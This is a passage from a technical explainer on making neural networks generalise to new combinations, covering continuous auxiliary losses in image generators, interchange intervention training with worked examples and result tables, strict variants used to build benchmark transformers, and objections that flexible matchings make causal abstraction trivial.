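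The result varied between random seeds, and the main comparison covers just two networks, so it is weak evidence that the change works reliably. The result also concerns which procedure the networks learned, not their accuracy on withheld combinations. Networks that shared weights across layers learned the stepwise solution more easily, without the data weighting, which fits ALBERT's advantage over BERT on LEGO.

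### Losses that prescribe no steps

An extra loss can help with new combinations even when it contains no information about the intended procedure. Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, trained image generators on simple shapes with three properties: circle or triangle, red or blue, and large or small. The training data covered four of the eight combinations. The hardest test was the small blue triangle, which differs in at least two properties from every combination in the training data.

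They first compared two kinds of generator. MaskGIT divides an image into discrete tokens from a fixed vocabulary and learns to predict the missing ones. DiT, a diffusion model, learns to remove noise from continuous vectors. DiT could generate the new combinations, while MaskGIT mostly failed.

The researchers then changed one difference at a time. The method of encoding images made little difference to the final result, and neither did training on masked images. The largest improvement came from replacing MaskGIT's choice among discrete tokens with a prediction of continuous values. The same contrast appeared in models that generate an image piece by piece:

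| Prediction | Combinations seen in training | New, one property changed | New, two properties changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete | 86.7% | 38.5% | 6.2% |
| Continuous | 90.2% | 64.1% | 46.9% |

Finally, they added a continuous loss to MaskGIT's discrete one. The network had to use the visible parts of an image to predict its own internal vectors for the hidden parts, with squared error as the loss. The targets came from a slowly updated copy of the network. This improved MaskGIT's results on new combinations, especially the hardest one, but they remained worse than the continuous models' results.

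The extra loss also changed the attention heads, although it set no targets for them. To find heads that mix properties, Farid and colleagues compared images that differed in one property, such as a large red square and a large blue one. They then disabled each head and measured how much the similarity between the model's representations changed. By this measure, fewer heads responded to several properties after training with the continuous loss. The most influential neurons for different combinations also overlapped less.

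Cleaner heads accompanied better generalisation, but the experiment doesn't show that one caused the other. The researchers speculate that a smoother loss makes it easier to store the properties separately. An additional loss with discrete targets would be a useful control, since any extra prediction task might organise the network's representations to some degree.

Even the diffusion model typically failed on some new combinations when the researchers hid each property's label 10% of the time during training.

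The AI Scientist, an automated research system, obtained a negative result with a regulariser intended to encourage compositional generalisation. The system, described in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), produced the idea, code, experiments and manuscript. Workshop reviewers gave the manuscript scores of 6, 7 and 6, high enough that the organisers would probably have accepted it if the team had not withdrawn it as planned.

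This is weak evidence against such losses. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and the team's own reviewers judged none of the system's three manuscripts good enough for the main conference. The system's common failures include implementing the main idea incorrectly, so a regulariser that didn't help in one of its experiments might still work.

### Training on swapped internal values

Interchange intervention training trains a network to use an intermediate result in the intended way. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) turned the test of swapping internal values between two inputs into a training loss.

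For the question about the capital of the country that a city lies in, the method works as follows:

1. Write the intended procedure as a causal model, a small program whose variables a researcher can set by hand. Here the city determines the country, and the country determines the capital.
2. Match the variable "country" to a part of the network, such as a block of units in one layer.
3. Choose a base input, Gdańsk, and a source input, Osaka.
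4. Set "country" in the causal model to its value for Osaka while the city remains Gdańsk. The procedure then gives "Tokyo".
5. Run the network on Osaka and record the values in the matched part. Run it on Gdańsk with these values inserted.
6. Train the network to answer "Tokyo" in this altered run.

Write C for the causal model, N for the network, V for the variable and Π(V) for the matched part. The loss, summed over pairs of a base input b and a source input s, is:

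L = Σ ℓ(C(b, with V from s), N(b, with Π(V) from s))

Here ℓ is an ordinary loss such as cross-entropy between the two answers. The network also trains on unaltered questions in the usual way.

Suppose a network has memorised the pair Gdańsk–Warsaw, but an attention loss has trained one of its heads to put a weight of 0.98 on "Poland". The attention loss is only −log 0.98, or about 0.02. After the swap, the network still answers "Warsaw" because of the memorised pair, and gives "Tokyo" a probability of perhaps 0.01. The interchange loss is then −log 0.01, or about 4.6.

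| Network | Attention loss | Interchange loss |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the country, prescribed attention pattern | Low | Low |
| Memorised the pair, prescribed attention pattern | Low | High |
| Uses the country, different attention pattern | High | Low |

In the memorising network, the gradient flows back from the answer to the layers above the matched part and trains them to turn a representation of Japan into "Tokyo". It then splits into two branches. One follows the inserted values back into the Osaka run and trains the earlier layers to put the right information there. The other follows the rest of the Gdańsk run and weakens any route that still leads to "Warsaw". The gradient of an attention loss doesn't reach the later layers or the guided head's own value matrix.

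A network can pass the swap even if the matched part already holds the capital instead of the country, and the same is true of the tests of use on a trained network.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the difference between correct answers and correct internals with a tiny network that computes "a and b". One unit should represent a and the other b, but each also depends slightly on the other input:

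unit 1 = 0.45a + 0.05b

unit 2 = 0.05a + 0.5b

With 1 for true and 0 for false, the network answers "true" when the units add up to more than 1. If both inputs are true, the sum is 1.05, and the network answers all four possible inputs correctly. In one swap, unit 1's value from a run where only a is true, 0.45, is inserted into a run where only b is true and unit 2 is 0.5. Under the procedure, the answer should be "true", because each unit should now represent a true input, but the sum is only 0.95, so the network answers "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps fail this way. One training update on a swap corrected all six and left the ordinary answers unchanged.

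### Results on new combinations of digits

The first large experiment used images of four handwritten digits arranged in a square. The top-left digit is a pointer. The answer is the top-right digit if the pointer is 0 to 3, the bottom-left digit if it is 4 to 6, and the bottom-right digit if it is 7 to 9. Training excluded certain digits from certain positions, such as 1, 2 and 3 from the top right, and the test used these withheld combinations of digit and position.

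Geiger and colleagues matched each digit to one quarter of an early layer in an image network. They compared interchange training with two alternatives that use the same knowledge of the task. In one, classifiers learned to identify each digit from its quarter of the layer, and their gradient also trained the network. In the other, the researchers pasted quarters of some images into others and added the results to the training data. Swap accuracy is the share of interventions after which the network's answer matches the procedure's.

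| Training | Accuracy, training data | Accuracy, new pairings | Swap accuracy, training data | Swap accuracy, new pairings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.10 | 0.00 | 88.80 | 20.60 |
| Classifiers | 99.64 | 0.00 | 89.35 | 20.50 |
| Pasted images | 99.40 | 90.90 | 98.90 | 92.00 |
| Swaps within the same position | 99.41 | 0.09 | 99.47 | 16.88 |
| Swaps between any positions | 99.60 | 93.93 | 99.00 | 94.85 |
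| Swaps between any positions and classifiers | 99.60 | 96.01 | 99.10 | 96.64 |

The classifiers alone made no difference. A network can contain the information needed for each step without combining it correctly. In SCAN, by contrast, the decoder received the counts back and could use them for the next action.

In swaps within the same position, the network followed the intended procedure 99.47% of the time on its training data, but it answered almost none of the new pairings correctly. Using an intermediate result as intended on familiar inputs therefore doesn't guarantee compositional generalisation.

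Swaps between positions work because they can copy the representation of a 2 from the bottom left to the top right, where no training image had a 2. The layers above then learn from a pairing of digit and position that the split was supposed to withhold. Pasting images does the same in the input, and it reached 90.9%. Most of the gain over ordinary training therefore seems to come from using the knowledge that the positions are interchangeable. Swapping inside the network added another three points.

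### Navigation and inference

A second experiment used ReaSCAN, where a network reads a command such as "walk to the yellow square" and has to guide an agent through a grid. The causal model identifies the target's size, colour and shape, finds its position, calculates the vertical and horizontal distances to it, and produces the actions. Geiger and colleagues matched the three properties with parts of a recurrent encoder's state, and the two distances with the two halves of the decoder's starting state.

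The withheld commands were about yellow squares in the colour test and small cylinders in the size test. The direction test used targets to the south-west, and the length test needed more than ten actions. The table gives average accuracy over three runs.

| Training | Colour | Size | Direction | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.98 | 41.67 | 0.00 | 5.72 |
| Classifiers | 76.91 | 39.46 | 0.00 | 9.05 |
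| Interchange | 74.12 | 65.65 | 0.26 | 10.20 |
| Interchange and classifiers | 80.37 | 74.84 | 14.72 | 25.82 |

Interchange training clearly helped with size. The classifiers did about as well on colour without it. Direction and length remained difficult even with both methods, although combining them worked much better than using either alone.

Sikarwar, Patel and Goyal (2022), in *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose*, argue that ReaSCAN's C2 split is unfair. Training commands join two relative clauses with "and", so both describe the target. In C2, "that is" replaces "and", so the second clause describes the object in the first. Nothing in the training data distinguishes these roles. When the researchers replaced every "and" with "that is" in the test sets, a transformer's predictions stayed the same 93.5% of the time on average. Geiger and colleagues used only commands without relative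 clauses, so this flaw doesn't affect their results.

The same paper raises the question of whether the extra loss is necessary. Its transformer, trained without interchange interventions, scored 99.6% on commands about yellow squares and 98.9% on commands about small cylinders. A recurrent baseline scored about 50% on both, close to the score of the ordinary network in Geiger and colleagues' experiment. The comparison is not exact because the two papers used different commands and training sets, but a better architecture seems to help more on these two tests than the extra loss does. Sikarwar and colleagues also found that a single attention head in a single layer can generalise to new combinations of properties on a simpler task.

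In the third experiment, BERT had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When the matched part was in layer 6 or later, interchange training brought both ordinary accuracy and swap accuracy close to 100%. Adding recombined sentences to the training data also gave almost perfect answers, but swap accuracy stayed very low. The two methods therefore produced networks with different internals but equally good answers, so the extra sentences would be enough for someone who only needs correct answers.

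Interchange training requires the researcher to supply more than an attention loss does, including a complete procedure that can answer altered questions and a suitable place in the network for each variable. Geiger and colleagues found that results depended substantially on the places chosen, and that matching digits to layers near the output did not work. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) applies the method to patients with type 1 diabetes, again starting from a causal graph and a matching of its variables to places in the network. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) treats this dependence on supplied structure as the main difference from its own approach, in which a network learns from the observed effects of interventions without a supplied causal model.

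### Penalising effects from unassigned parts

Interchange training tests only the parts of the network that the researcher has matched to variables. Suppose a matched part holds "Poland", but an unmatched head in a later layer reads it and passes it on. Replacing "Poland" with "Japan" in the matched part also changes what the later head receives. The network then answers "Tokyo" and the loss is low, even though the answer depends on a head with no role in the intended procedure.

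A strict variant of the method also intervenes on unassigned parts and trains the network to give the same answer when those parts change. If the later head takes its value from the Osaka run while everything else comes from the Gdańsk run, the answer should still be "Warsaw". In the example, the answer would change, so training would have to move the head's computation to an assigned part.

*InterpBench* (2024) uses this variant to build 86 small transformers with known internal procedures, so that researchers can check whether their methods for analysing networks find the right parts. Training continued until every network passed all the ordinary and all the strict swaps on validation data. One network, with six layers of four heads each, carries out a simplified version of a procedure that earlier work found in GPT-2. But the validation inputs were random samples, so the perfect scores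 don't measure generalisation to withheld combinations.

The strict requirement also removes backup routes like those Tang and colleagues' transformer developed in ordinary training. A strictly trained network should be easier to analyse but could be more sensitive to damage in its assigned parts.

### When the matching does the work

Passing a swap test is weaker evidence that a network follows a simple procedure if the matching between the two can be arbitrarily complicated. Critics argued in 2025 that causal abstraction, the claim that such a procedure describes what the network does, becomes trivial when the matching is flexible enough.

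Matchings don't have to pick out individual units. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes interventions that translate the network's state into new variables, make the swap there and translate the result back. The translation only has to be one-to-one. Consider a network that has memorised the capital for each of four cities and never represents a country. A researcher could translate its state for each city into a pair:

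| State for | Translation | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gdańsk | (Poland, 1) | Warsaw |
| Kraków | (Poland, 2) | Warsaw |
| Osaka | (Japan, 1) | Tokyo |
| Kyoto | (Japan, 2) | Tokyo |

To swap the country between Gdańsk and Osaka, the researcher changes (Poland, 1) to (Japan, 1) and translates back. This gives exactly the state for Osaka, and the network answers "Tokyo". Every other swap also gives the predicted answer. The network appears to use the country, but the only table matching cities to countries is in the translation.

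One response is to restrict the translation. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which studies the language model Alpaca, matches each variable to a subspace (a set of directions in the network's internal vectors) and requires different variables' subspaces to be at right angles. This leaves much less room for a hidden table, but it could miss a real intermediate result that the network stores in a more complicated form.

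The objection is weaker against interchange training as Geiger and colleagues used it, because they chose fixed blocks of units before training, so the network had to change to pass the swaps. It is stronger when someone searches for a matching in an already trained network. In that case, testing the matching on cities left out of the search would help, because the table above has no entry for Lyon.

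Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose a standard that might also exclude such cases. An explanation must describe each part of the network in enough detail to reconstruct what that part does, and the shortest explanation that does so is best. A translation with an entry for every city would make an explanation long, if the translation's length is counted. The researcher still chooses how accurate the reconstruction must be and on which inputs, so two people could apply the standard to the same network and disagree about whether the network works in stages.
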